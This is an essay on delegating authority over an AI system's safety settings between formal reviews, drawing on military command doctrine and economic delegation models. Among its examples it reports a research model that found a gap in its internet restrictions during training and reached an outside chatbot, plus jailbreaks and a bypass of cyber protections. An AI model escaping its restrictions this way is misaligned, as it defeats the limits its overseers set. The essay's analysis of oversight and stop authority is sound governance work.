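# Who may change an AI system's safety settings between formal reviews: delegation and accountability

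## Safety settings, formal reviews and the time between them

A company that offers an AI system to the public, such as a chatbot or a coding assistant, releases it with a set of safety settings. A safety setting is any adjustable part of the running system that limits harm, such as a filter, a standing instruction, a list of tools the system may use, or a cap on how many people can reach it. Before release, a named body conducts a formal review, in which it examines the model, its safeguards and the deployment plan, and approves the package or sends it back. The next review may be months away, or may happen only when an event triggers it. In the meantime, people at the company continue to adjust the settings, and each such adjustment is a mid-cycle change. Whoever makes one needs delegated authority, which is decision-making power that a higher body has given to a named person or team and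 can take back.

### The kinds of setting

Settings differ in how fast someone can change them, and in how much is really undone when someone changes them back.

The system prompt contains standing instructions that a service's operator gives the model before any user message. An employee can rewrite it or restore the old text in minutes, which makes it a natural stopgap. Anthropic (2026), the maker of the Claude models, still includes on its policy page an October 2024 plan for dealing with jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model past its safeguards. Where engineers could not patch a jailbreak at once, the company planned to adjust the model's prompting to reinforce the limits. However, testing such a change takes longer than writing it, and nobody can fully predict how changing one sentence will affect millions of conversations.

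A classifier is a separate model that scores inputs or outputs and blocks or flags those above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, the filter blocks a message that scores 0.7. If the threshold is raised to 0.8, the same message passes, so a higher threshold means a looser filter. Raising or lowering the threshold takes minutes, but lowering it again does not recall answers sent in the meantime. Changing what the classifier looks for takes much longer. Anthropic needed several weeks to rewrite the rules behind the biology classifier for its Claude Fable 5 model and then retrain and test the classifier, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards*.

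Filters also have drawbacks when they work as designed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested its filter on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from Anthropic's public chatbot, and refusals rose by 0.38%. If that means percentage points, the filter caused about 19 more refusals in the sample, or 3,800 per million conversations. It also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

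Trained refusals are part of the model itself, because the developer has trained it to turn down certain requests. Changing them takes more training, typically weeks or months, and the model's behaviour can still lag behind the written rules. When OpenAI revised its public rules for model behaviour in October 2026, it conceded that its current models did not yet fully reflect them, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Developers usually undo a bad round of training by going back to an earlier version of the model, which also loses whatever the newer version did better.

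Tool and network permissions determine what a system can do beyond producing text. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for severe risks, lists possible limits on internet access, login credentials, file access and retaining information between sessions. An engineer can usually grant or withdraw a permission in minutes, but withdrawing it does not recall an email the system has already sent.

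Monitoring coverage is the share of a system's activity that automated checks or human reviewers watch. Monitoring is easy to turn off, but turning it on takes computing capacity and staff. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute. A period without monitoring also leaves a gap in the record, which the company can fill afterwards only if it kept the logs.

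Exemptions loosen safeguards for users the company trusts. Anthropic's 2024 plan was to vet a partner's trustworthiness and the benefit of its work, and to treat that vetting as compensation for the weaker filter. An exemption may be just an entry on a list, which is quick to add and quick to remove if someone remembers it is there. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, described an 11-month gap when the biology classifiers did not cover exchanges with the company's contractors.

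The last setting is the share of users a release reaches. OpenAI counts gradual release to wider groups among its safeguards because it can watch for abuse at each step. A company that runs a model on its own servers can reduce this share within minutes. It can't do this once it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because other people then have copies on their own machines.

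### What a formal review decides

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI staff compile a report on what the model can do and, where its capabilities call for safeguards, another on how well those safeguards work. An internal advisory group reads this evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, "or a person designated by them", makes the final decision and accepts whatever risk remains. A committee of the board can look into that decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI (2025) added in a statement on its voluntary commitments that the committee may delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved.

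Other companies arrange this differently, and the rules keep changing. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the policies of twelve companies. All twelve contained deployment safeguards and some form of accountability, and nine set out when evaluations take place. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, and by November its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and from there to the public.

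An approval covers one combination of model, safeguards and deployment plan, and it no longer applies if that combination changes enough. A re-review trigger defines which changes must go back to formal review. OpenAI's 2025 framework has one for significant changes in deployment conditions that leave the earlier reports "no longer reasonably applicable". Its examples are releasing the weights, adding significant new features and enabling fine-tuning, which is further training on a customer's own data. Changing a classifier threshold is not among the examples, though it might still qualify. The advisory group settles doubtful cases, but someone has to recognize that a case is doubtful and bring it to the group.

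### Why changes cannot all wait

Formal reviews are scheduled months apart. In 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its scheduled capability evaluations from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed testing. But new attacks can appear between reviews. According to Punto Informatico's *Fable 5*, Anthropic temporarily blocked Fable 5 after Amazon found a way around its cyber protections. A company that had to wait for the next scheduled review would have left that hole open until then.

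False alarms are harder to foresee because some of the evidence exists only after release. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes a later version of the same kind of filter, takes its refusal rates from the first week of live traffic, so they weren't available to any review before launch.

When a filter or monitoring service fails, someone also has to decide, possibly at night, whether the operator should run without it or turn everyone away. OpenAI made that choice in advance for its research systems. According to *Control Room*, its November 2026 post about a central service for tracking and stopping model workloads, model output stops if that service goes down. New features add more ordinary pressure, since a new tool can't be used until someone grants permission for it.

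Companies have some procedures for urgent cases. OpenAI's advisory group, for example, has a fast track for when a risk of severe harm develops quickly. A filter that blocks too many harmless users may not qualify.

### Four powers, and who answers for them

The question of who may change a safety setting covers four separate powers. Proposing a change means asking for it and making the case. Approving it means deciding that it may go ahead. Carrying it out means editing the number or text in the live system. The fourth power, called stop authority, is the power to halt a system or a training run immediately, without waiting for anyone more senior to agree.

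In practice, one engineer with access to the live configuration can often do all four. The standard remedy is to separate approval from execution. For the security of its most capable models, OpenAI requires staff to authorise, document, test and approve every change to systems and infrastructure before it goes live. It also requires a way to roll back changes and more than one approver for critical parts.

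Stopping a system needs separate treatment because a stop that waits for approval may come too late. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models found a gap in its internet restrictions during training and reached an outside chatbot. The monitoring system caught this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run continued until staff shut it down manually about two and a half hours later. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as blaming "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". OpenAI now says a model's output ends at most 35 seconds after a decision to intervene, which excludes the time a person needs to decide. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that the company already had operational tools to take down deployments of models in public use before it built Control Room.

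Authority is the power to decide, while accountability is the duty to answer for what happens. A board or an executive can delegate authority, normally with bounds, the written limits within which the holder may act without asking. Anyone who needs to depart from a safety requirement that otherwise applies must get a waiver, a recorded permission to do so. Delegating a decision does not remove accountability for it. An executive who lets a product team move a threshold still answers for the choice of team, the bounds and the supervision. To keep accountability clear when many people are involved, a company can name an accountable owner for each setting, one person who must answer for it and its consequences, whoever made the change.

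### Tightening and loosening

Tightening a setting makes the system allow less, and loosening it makes the system allow more. A filter that is too loose may let through something rare and very damaging, and the company may learn of it late or never, since a user who got dangerous help has no reason to report it. A filter that is too tight causes smaller harms many times a day, and the people affected complain.

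Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a broad filter on biology questions because it judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. The filter also flagged questions from students, people asking about symptoms, and health workers who wanted help with clinical tasks. When it flagged a question, the system handed the user over to another model, which Anthropic calls a fallback. In August 2026 the company loosened the filter, and fallbacks fell by about 85% in testing, as NDTV Profit reported. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) gives the same figure and notes that virology and toxicology stayed off limits. The figure does not measure how many dangerous requests now get through, which a reviewer would want to know at least as much, though Anthropic did test whether the retrained filter still caught harmful content.

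This problem is worse in security work, because a defender probing her own network may type the same requests as an attacker probing someone else's.

A rule that let anyone tighten safety settings but required senior approval for every loosening would protect against the worst outcomes. But restrictions would pile up because they would be easy to add and slow to remove, and the delay would hurt patients and researchers. The distinction between tightening and loosening is also not always clear. A retrained classifier can block less of one thing and more of another. And if an engineer tightens a filter in an emergency and reverses the change three days later, the reversal is a loosening, even though it only restores what the review had approved.

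### The assistant on day 20

Suppose a formal review approves an AI assistant for release to 5% of users. Under the approved settings, a classifier blocks any message scoring 0.6 or higher, and the assistant may use a short list of tools that includes web search and reading uploaded files but not sending email. The next review is due on day 90. On day 20, complaints are mounting because the classifier is blocking pharmacists who ask about maximum doses and network administrators who ask about a known software flaw. A product manager wants to raise the threshold to 0.8.

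She may well be right, but she hears from blocked users every morning and never from those the filter should have stopped.

Her request raises several questions. May she approve the change, or only propose it? If someone else must approve it, is that person held to a limit, such as 0.7, and who set it? The review covered test results for 0.6, so does any of that evidence still apply at 0.8? Would a narrower change be enough, such as an exemption for verified pharmacists? If another team, within its own limits, widened the release from 5% of users to all of them in the same week, twenty times as many people would use the assistant with a filter setting that nobody had reviewed. Who would notice, given that each team had made only one permitted change? Who may switch the assistant off on a Sunday without asking the product manager? And if a user gets help on day 25 that leads to an injury,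 is the manager accountable, or the engineer who entered the new number, or the executive who signed the original approval?

### Where the evidence comes from

Direct evidence on these questions from inside AI companies is thin, and most of it comes from the companies themselves. Their published policies show what they have promised. Their reports give some evidence of what they do, but *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, cautions that Anthropic's new risk reports "still largely rely on self-reporting". Such reports can still be candid. In the one that disclosed the 11-month gap, Anthropic also downgraded its own verdict from February, as Constantin noted. Companies often don't publish figures that would help an outsider judge their practice. OpenAI has not published how often it has used Control Room to end a job, or how many of those stops were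 false alarms, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*.

Other fields have worked on delegation for longer. Military doctrine and the change-control rules for nuclear plants, medical devices and software record what organisations settled on after long practice. But few of those organisations tried the alternatives side by side, and a nuclear plant changes far more slowly than a chatbot. Economic models show what follows if a subordinate knows more than her superior but wants something slightly different, though a given product team may not fit that description. Experiments can isolate a single cause, such as whether people blame a boss less when a deputy made the choice, but they usually involve small stakes and strangers.

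Statutes and court rulings establish a company's duties and to whom it owes them, but provide little evidence of how often companies comply. Investigations of failures, from aircraft crashes to faulty updates of the chatbots Grok and GPT-4o, give the most detailed account of who changed what and when. They cover only cases that went wrong, so they cannot show how often the same arrangements worked.

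## Military doctrine: commander's intent and rules of engagement

Mission command is the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and leaving the method to them. If an officer finds that the bridge in his orders no longer exists, he can look for another crossing without waiting for a general who is miles away and doesn't know the bridge is gone. Western armies combine mission command with rules of engagement, which are orders about when and how troops may use force, and which keep some of those decisions for senior people.

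### From Prussia to current doctrine

The usual history begins with Napoleon's defeat of the Prussian army at Jena in 1806. According to the U.S. Army doctrine manual *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019), Prussian reformers realised that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did, and needed authority to act on what they saw. The manual misdates Jena to 1809 and counts Helmuth von Moltke, a small child at the time of the battle, among the reformers.

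In *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, David Stahel traces what became Auftragstaktik, roughly "leading by task", to an order of December 1858 by Prince William, then regent of Prussia. He treats the reforms after Jena, half a century earlier, only as preparation. William told his generals to oppose premature interference by superiors because it spoiled officers' enjoyment of the service and kept them from learning independence. Moltke, by then head of the general staff, held that no plan reaches with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. He also warned that a commander who keeps intervening does other people's work badly and takes on more than he can do.

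Many Prussian officers distrusted the idea of letting units act on their own judgement. Infantry attacks had become complicated, and the critics feared that independent units would no longer concentrate their fire in the right place. The field manual of 1888 favoured independence, but the argument continued into the next century. The critics turned out to be partly right. Stahel notes that by the Second World War, senior German officers sometimes pursued operations of their own choosing and claimed to be following their orders "to destroy the enemy", an aim broad enough to justify almost anything.

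In its doctrine, the US Army now treats mission command as its general approach to command, and its 2019 manual also implements a NATO agreement on commanding allied land forces. The British Army announced in 1987 that it would adopt mission command. Under British doctrine, commanders explain the effect they want and the reason for it, provide the resources, and impose as few controls as they can. Their subordinates work out how to achieve that effect.

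### What an intent statement contains

A commander's intent is a short statement of why an operation is taking place and what should be true when it ends. Under the U.S. Army manual, it may have three parts. The purpose gives the broader reason for the operation and connects it to what the higher commander wants. The key tasks are what the force as a whole must do, such as hold a certain hill. The statement doesn't assign them to particular units. The end state describes the conditions the commander wants afterwards for friendly forces, the enemy, the terrain and civilians. Commanders write the statement themselves and, where possible, deliver it in person. A statement longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long, because soldiers two levels below the commander should be able to remember it.

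The manual's model is a letter from Ulysses Grant to William Sherman in April 1864, during the American Civil War. Grant wanted Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army, push into the interior and damage the enemy's resources for war. He left the plan of campaign to Sherman but asked to see it. Sherman sent his plan within the week and added that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against other Union forces. The reply let Grant confirm that Sherman had understood the purpose and object, if necessary, before the campaign began.

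An intent statement also limits what subordinates may do. They should follow their orders until the orders no longer fit the situation, and then act to achieve what the commander wanted. The manual calls this disciplined initiative. If there is time, they report first and recommend a course of action. If they are unsure whether to call the commander or seize a brief opportunity, they should act, as long as the action stays within the intent.

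Doctrine makes this freedom depend on several conditions. Commanders keep assessing their subordinates' competence and give more authority to those who have shown good judgement. Commanders and subordinates must also trust each other, because officers who expect punishment for an honest mistake will wait for instructions. Everyone needs a shared understanding of the situation and the aim, which they build and maintain through common training and constant communication. Even when these conditions are met, commanders tighten control over operations that depend on close timing. For example, they set a precise schedule for the landing phase of a helicopter assault but plan the ground fighting that follows more loosely.

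### How much of this armies practise

Soldiers complain that armies preach mission command more than they practise it. In the US Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*, General Stephen Townsend, then head of the Army's training and doctrine command, conceded that many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere". Army leaders blamed mandatory training, which had taken away junior leaders' chances to lead, and the 2019 manual was partly a response. The Strategy Bridge's *The Language of Mission Command and the Necessity of an Historical Approach* argues that the US Army is about a century behind in adopting the command culture that mission command needs. The Forge's *Mission Command Unfinished Business* argues that few Australians really practise the German method, partly because their doctrine gives them no leeway to vary or ignore an order. A 2004 internal British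 review of the invasion of Iraq found that orders were much more detailed than they had been twenty years earlier, even though the army had adopted mission command in between.

German commanders were less free than their reputation suggests. Stahel summarises an archival study by the historian Marco Sigg of how the German army used the method between 1869 and 1945. In three divisions from the Second World War, Sigg found that junior commanders seldom acted independently, because their superiors had radios and tended to lead from the front, and so could direct them closely. A German training document from 1944 put departures from orders at 5%, though this seems to be a rule of thumb rather than a count. Generals claimed a great deal of freedom and often used it to exceed their orders, out of ambition and rivalry as well as judgement. Sigg's divisions were mostly defending on the Eastern Front,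 so junior officers in an attacking army may have acted alone more often. Historians also cannot test whether tighter control would have led to worse results in a given battle.

Still, Sigg's explanation matters for companies. If radios reduced the need for delegation, messaging software should reduce it further, since a product manager can reach her superiors in minutes. The case for letting her decide therefore has to rest on what she knows and how little time her superiors have.

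### Rules of engagement

An intent statement leaves the method open, but rules of engagement cover methods that kill people or widen a conflict. The *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020), a reference work for US military lawyers, describes the American standing rules as a common template for self-defence and for using force to accomplish a mission. The edition it covers took effect in June 2005 and replaced versions from 1994 and 2000. The Department of Defense (2023) released a copy in response to a records request. It shows how the system works, although most of the individual measures are redacted.

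The standing rules cover US military operations abroad, and the Secretary of Defense approves them. Commanders adapt them to a particular mission through supplemental measures, numbered entries that authorise an action or restrict it. The numbering of the general list shows who decides:

| Measures | Who may use them | Who may take that power away |
|---|---|---|
| 001–099 | Commanders who have the Secretary of Defense's approval | The Secretary |
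| 100–199 | Combatant commanders, the senior officers who each run US operations in a region or field | The Secretary |
| 200 and above | Subordinate commanders | Any higher authority |

Commanders fairly low in the hierarchy therefore hold most of these powers until a superior withholds one. The standing rules are also permissive, so a commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless a supplemental measure restricts it or it needs approval from above. Separate rules inside the United States reverse this default, so a commander needs the Secretary's permission to use any weapon or tactic that the rules do not approve. An organisation can choose either default for different parts of its work.

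Commanders at every level may restrict the rules that the Secretary has approved, but they need permission to loosen a superior's rules. In one sample message in the released copy, a task force commander worried about crime asks to use riot-control agents such as pepper spray. He addresses the request to the combatant commander and copies in the Secretary.

This asymmetry exists because a superior's limit may rest on something the subordinate can't see, such as a promise to an ally or a fear of drawing in another country. Someone who tightens the rule stays within the risk the superior has already accepted. But tightening can do harm too, since troops who aren't allowed to shoot may fail in their mission or die. Commanders who restrict the Secretary's rules must therefore notify the Secretary as soon as practicable. Anyone can add a restriction, but superiors hear about it and can remove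 it, which helps stop restrictions from piling up.

Self-defence is the main exception to control from above. Unit commanders always keep the right, and the obligation, to defend their units against a hostile act or a demonstrated intention to commit one, even when they serve under a multinational force with stricter rules. An attack may leave no time to ask permission, and few soldiers would obey a rule that required them to wait for it while their lives were in danger. Force used in self-defence must be necessary and proportionate, and troops should give a warning when circumstances allow. A unit commander may also restrict individual self-defence by members of the unit, which helps prevent one frightened soldier from drawing the whole unit into a fight. Only the President or the Secretary of Defense may extend protection to designated foreign forces or civilians.

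Militaries combine wide discretion over means with tight control over certain permissions. A ship's captain may choose the course, the speed and the order in which to search an area. But within the Department of Defense, only the Secretary may approve an operation to intercept shipping, which could interfere with other countries' freedom of navigation. The captain needs that approval even if the interception would serve a clearly stated purpose well.

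### The Black Hawk shootdown

Rules of engagement protect people only if troops know and follow them. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The fighters were enforcing a no-fly zone that protected Kurdish refugees, and the crew of a radar plane was supposed to keep track of every aircraft. Commanders had written cautious rules of engagement to slow down any confrontation.

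Fighters were supposed to search the zone before any other allied aircraft entered. Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, found that the Black Hawk helicopters had an official exemption because they flew so often to a town just inside the zone, but nobody had told the fighter pilots. The helicopters also stayed on a different radio frequency, which commanders had accepted as a safety measure because the helicopters lacked the fighters' newer anti-jamming radios. The fighter pilots had orders to switch to an older radio mode when talking to certain aircraft, but the list of those aircraft left out Black Hawks.

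The fighter pilots detected two unknown aircraft and reported them twice to the radar plane, whose crew did not warn them that friendly helicopters were in the area. Each pilot then made one pass, probably too fast and too far away to see the helicopters' markings. The lead pilot mistook them for Iraqi Hinds and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman radioed "tally two", and the pilots fired. The wingman later testified that he had meant only that he saw two helicopters.

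An officer aboard the radar plane had the authority to stop the F-15 pilots. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, found that the pilots were required to report unidentified aircraft to this officer but did not. About a week earlier, other F-15 pilots had at first ignored such an officer's order to break off an interception, and the director of operations had orally reminded pilots of the reporting rule. Yet a representative of the accident board told GAO that such reporting "may not have been common practice". The air commander wrongly testified that the officer had no power to decide, and this kind of authority is unlikely to be effective when a senior commander doesn't know it exists.

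In *Friendly Fire*, Snook calls the underlying process practical drift, the slow separation of what people do from what the written procedure requires. A unit finds a shortcut that suits its work, nothing goes wrong, and the shortcut becomes normal. Other units don't notice because they seldom depend on the first one. When they suddenly do, each unit expects the others to be following the written rules. The danger in 1994 could build up without months of reckless behavior, because each local habit looked reasonable to the people who had it.

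Drift explains only part of the case. The exemption from the entry rule was official, but it caused the same confusion as an unofficial shortcut because the people it endangered never heard of it. Officials also told GAO about poor discipline among F-15 pilots and a rivalry with F-16 pilots that may have hurried the attack. Leveson and colleagues cite a count of more than 130 mistakes, so any single-cause account leaves most of them out. At least one repair was simple, and within 24 hours commanders had changed the rules of engagement and added helicopter flight times to the daily flight schedule.

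### Who answers for a delegated decision

Under the U.S. Army manual, commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility. Subordinates answer to their commander for how they use the authority, and the commander answers to the next level up for everything that happens in the command. That gives commanders a reason to keep checking on their subordinates after delegating.

After the shootdown, according to GAO, the military investigated 14 officers and tried one, the senior director on the radar plane, whom the court acquitted. Ten received letters of reprimand, admonition or counselling, and three faced no action. The task force commander received a letter of admonition and moved to a post without command. The Air Force later barred the two pilots from flying duties for three years. A commander can thus be responsible under doctrine and face only a damaged career, because criminal punishment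 requires proof of more than that responsibility.

The case of Tomoyuki Yamashita concerned how much a commander must do to control his troops. Yamashita commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines from October 1944, and his troops murdered, raped and tortured civilians on a huge scale. An American military commission convicted him in December 1945 of failing to control them and sentenced him to death. The US Supreme Court let the conviction stand in 1946. It held that the law of war obliges commanders to take appropriate measures within their power to control their troops, but it did not review the evidence.

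Two justices dissented. Frank Murphy objected that nobody had charged Yamashita with ordering the atrocities or even with knowing about them. He wrote that American forces had done all they could to destroy Yamashita's communications and his control over his army, and then punished him for having lost control. Wiley Rutledge objected that the commission had admitted hearsay and given the defence too little time to prepare. The prosecution had argued that Yamashita must have permitted or secretly ordered crimes so widespread. That inference may have been correct, but the commission never made clear what it believed he knew, so later courts could not tell whether he was guilty because he knew, because he should have known, or simply because he was in command.

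Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, a military commander is liable for international crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing or about to commit those crimes. He must also have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within his power to prevent the crimes, stop them or report them for prosecution, and the crimes must have resulted from his failure to exercise proper control. The knowledge test is narrower for civilian superiors, who must have known of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

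The "should have known" test removes a commander's incentive to stay ignorant. Critics object that under this test a commander can be convicted of a grave crime for what amounts to carelessness. The law partly addresses this by requiring only measures within the commander's power. In 2018 the International Criminal Court's appeal judges acquitted the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba of crimes by troops he had sent to the Central African Republic, partly because the trial judges had not properly considered how little a distant commander could do.

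Article 28 does not apply to an executive whose company carelessly loosens a chatbot's filter. But the same questions are useful in judging her: whether she could control the people who made the change, what information reached her or should have, and what she did about it. Under a doctrine of undelegated responsibility, she could not avoid these questions by arranging to receive no reports.

### Orders for the assistant on day 20

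The company with the over-cautious assistant, whose filter was blocking pharmacists and network administrators by day 20, could use both military instruments. Its intent statement might read:

> The purpose is to give useful answers to people with ordinary professional questions, and to give nobody real help with injuring people or breaking into computer systems. The key tasks until day 90 are to find out which professionals the filter blocks wrongly, fix this with the narrowest change that works, and test every loosening for dangerous answers before users see it. The end state on day 90 is half as many wrongful blocks, no increase in dangerous answers in tests since the review, and a log that explains every change.

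The permissions might look like this, with illustrative numbers:

| Who | May decide without asking | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Review body | Any higher threshold; sending email; release to more than 5% of users | Examines new evidence first |
| Head of safety | Threshold up to 0.7 for everyone, or up to 0.8 for verified pharmacists and network administrators | Reruns the review's tests first; the review body can withdraw this power |
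| Product manager | Threshold below 0.6, and its return to 0.6 | Tells the head of safety the same day |
| Any engineer on duty | Switching the assistant off | Reports at once; only the head of safety may switch it back on |

The product manager could not raise the threshold to 0.8 for everyone. She could ask the head of safety that morning to raise it for verified pharmacists, the kind of narrow change the intent favours. If she lowers the threshold in an emergency, she may restore it to 0.6 herself, since the review approved that value. Like self-defence, the engineer's power to switch the assistant off needs no permission. It is less dangerous, because self-defence allows soldiers to use force that their orders might otherwise forbid, while an engineer who stops the assistant can only make it do less.

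The comparison with an army is limited in several ways. Officers share schools, exercises and a vocabulary, so they can usually agree on what a short statement of intent means. A product manager and a safety engineer who both joined recently may disagree about what counts as "real help", and would need to work through many past cases together before relying on the phrase. Under military law, disobeying a lawful order is an offence, and an officer can't simply resign in the middle of an operation. A company can dismiss the product manager, but it may also pay her a bonus for growth, which could give her a reason to loosen the safety settings.

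The biggest difference between military decisions and changes to an AI system's safety settings is the role of an enemy. A 1941 field manual, which the U.S. Army still quotes in its doctrine, says that inaction deserves harsher censure than an error of judgement. On a battlefield, the enemy uses every hour of delay. Attackers who have found a way around a filter do the same, so a company has good reason to let junior staff tighten settings or stop a system quickly. But the military preference for acting when in doubt is a poor guide to loosening settings, because no attacker gains when a pharmacist waits a day for an answer, and a mistaken loosening reaches every user of the setting at once.

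## Economic theory: how wide the bounds should be

In the orders for the assistant, the head of safety could raise the filter threshold to 0.7. That number was only illustrative, and military doctrine gives no way to calculate a better one. Economists have studied how to set such limits since the 1970s and call this the delegation problem. Their models are much simpler than any company, but they show what a good limit depends on and how far it moves when conditions change.

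### The delegation problem

A principal, such as a head of safety, has the power to decide. An agent, such as a product manager, knows more about the case but wants something slightly different. The principal can't use pay to align their interests, perhaps because nobody can measure the harm the agent avoided. The principal can only choose which actions to allow, and the agent then picks the one she prefers.

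Bengt Holmström posed the delegation problem in 1977 and returned to it in *On The Theory of Delegation* (1984). The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) defines it as choosing the set of permitted actions that gives the principal the highest expected payoff, given that the agent will pick the action she prefers from that set. The set might contain one fixed setting, a few separate options or a continuous range. Alonso and Matouschek showed in *Optimal delegation* (2008) that a single range is best when the two parties' preferences are sufficiently aligned.

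### The standard case

Let t be the right permissiveness for a setting, between 0 (strict) and 1 (loose). The product manager can see t, while her superior knows only that every value is equally likely. If the manager chooses a, the superior's loss is (a − t)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss, whether the setting is too loose or too strict. The manager prefers t + b, where b is her bias towards looseness. These are positions on an abstract scale and don't correspond to classifier thresholds.

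With full discretion, the manager chooses t + b, even if that is above 1, and the superior's loss is b². With no discretion, the superior's best choice is to fix the setting at 1/2, which gives her an expected loss of 1/12, or about 0.083.

Now suppose the superior sets a cap, c, and allows anything below it. When t is below c − b, the manager gets what she wants and the loss is b². When t is higher, she settles for c and the loss is (c − t)². Averaging over all values of t gives

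L(c) = b²(c − b) + b³/3 + (1 − c)³/3.

The first term covers cases where the cap makes no difference, and the other two cover cases where it binds. The slope of this function is b² − (1 − c)², which is zero when c = 1 − b. The best cap is therefore 1 − b, for any b up to 1/2, and it reduces the expected loss to b² − 4b³/3. Holmström proved that no other set of permitted actions gives a lower expected loss in this setting.

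| Bias b | Best cap | Loss with full discretion | Loss with best cap | Loss with fixed setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.160 | 0.075 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

With a bias of 0.2, the manager would exceed the cap of 0.8 whenever t is above 0.6. The average of t over those cases is 0.8, so the cap equals the superior's best guess for them. But when t is 0.95, both the manager and the superior would prefer a looser setting than 0.8, which the cap forbids. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) notes that the best cap on a single decision always has this drawback.

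The superior has no reason to add a lower limit. The manager already wants every setting looser than it should be, so a lower limit could only make the settings looser still. Similarly, under the American rules of engagement, commanders may restrict a superior's rules but need permission to loosen them.

The range should narrow as the manager's and superior's interests diverge. Once b passes about 0.29, letting the manager choose any setting is worse than fixing the setting, but a capped range is still better than either. At b = 1/2, the manager wants at least 0.5 in every case, so she always chooses the cap, and the result is the same as if the superior had fixed the setting there.

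### When loosening too far costs more

For a filter on dangerous information, it is hard to believe that leaving a pharmacist's question unanswered is as bad as an equally large error in the other direction, as the standard case assumes. If an error on the loose side is instead k times as bad as an equal error on the strict side, the slope becomes kb² − (1 − c)², and the best cap becomes 1 − b√k.

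If k is 9 and the bias is still 0.2, the best cap falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and the expected loss is 0.168. The best fixed setting is now 0.25, with an expected loss of 0.188, so discretion still helps, but only a little. A superior who kept the old cap of 0.8 would have an expected loss of 0.243, which is worse than allowing no discretion. At k = 16, discretion has no value, even though the manager's bias hasn't changed.

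This calculation still leaves out catastrophes. Suppose any setting above 0.7 carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a loss of 100. That adds 0.1 to the expected loss each time the manager goes above 0.7, which is more than the entire loss from a fixed setting in the standard case. Nobody can say with confidence whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in ten thousand, and the right cap depends almost entirely on that number. A company can't calculate a cap for this kind of harm from complaints and routine test results, so it needs a limit that stays in place until someone produces evidence about the rare cases.

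### If the company misjudges the manager

The best cap depends on the manager's bias, b, which the superior might not know. If she thinks b is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.4, her best cap is 0.68, slightly lower than the 0.70 she would choose if she knew it was 0.3. Large biases do disproportionate damage, so she has reason to set a somewhat tighter cap when she is unsure of the bias.

Some people prefer settings that are too strict. A safety engineer who expects to be blamed for every dangerous answer, but not for blocking pharmacists, may want t − 0.2. A cap doesn't constrain him. By symmetry, he needs a lower limit of 0.2, which reduces the expected loss from 0.040 to 0.029, just as the cap did for the product manager. Leaving tightening unrestricted is therefore good advice only for people who lean towards looseness.

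A range is useless if the agent wants the same thing whatever the facts are. If the manager's bonus depends only on growth, she may choose the cap every time, and her superior learns nothing from her choice. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) analyses agents like this. With such agents, it is better for the agent to make a proposal and the principal to either accept it or fall back on an outside option.

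With a new product, the superior may not know how likely each value of t is. *Prior-Free Delegation* (2026) considers a superior who wants the best guaranteed result instead of the best average. If she and the agent disagree little in the strictest cases and more as t rises, she can let the agent decide in the strict cases without weakening that guarantee. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about small disagreements. If those disagreements would do too much harm to tolerate, however, the permitted set should contain a default and then a gap, so that the agent must either stay at the default or make a large move. This kind of rule would stop a product manager from loosening a filter a little every week.

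The superior must also keep her word. If she knows the bias is 0.2 and sees the manager choose 0.5, she can infer that t is 0.3 and change the setting herself. Managers who expect this will start asking for more than they want. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) replaced the binding promise with a long-lived principal who deals with one agent after another and so has a reputation to protect. For small biases, the best arrangement was threshold delegation, in which the agent decides up to a limit and the principal decides beyond it.

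Paperwork can also deter a manager from loosening safety settings. Ambrus and Egorov (2009), in *Delegation and Nonmonetary Incentives*, found that a principal can benefit from demanding busywork from an agent who chooses certain actions, even though the demand also hurts the principal by making the agent more reluctant to take the job. A company can do better than busywork by asking for something it needs anyway, such as a written account of what the manager tested.

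### Trading one setting against another

Most product managers look after several settings. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* shows that a principal can gain by linking two decisions, letting the agent go further on one if she holds back on the other.

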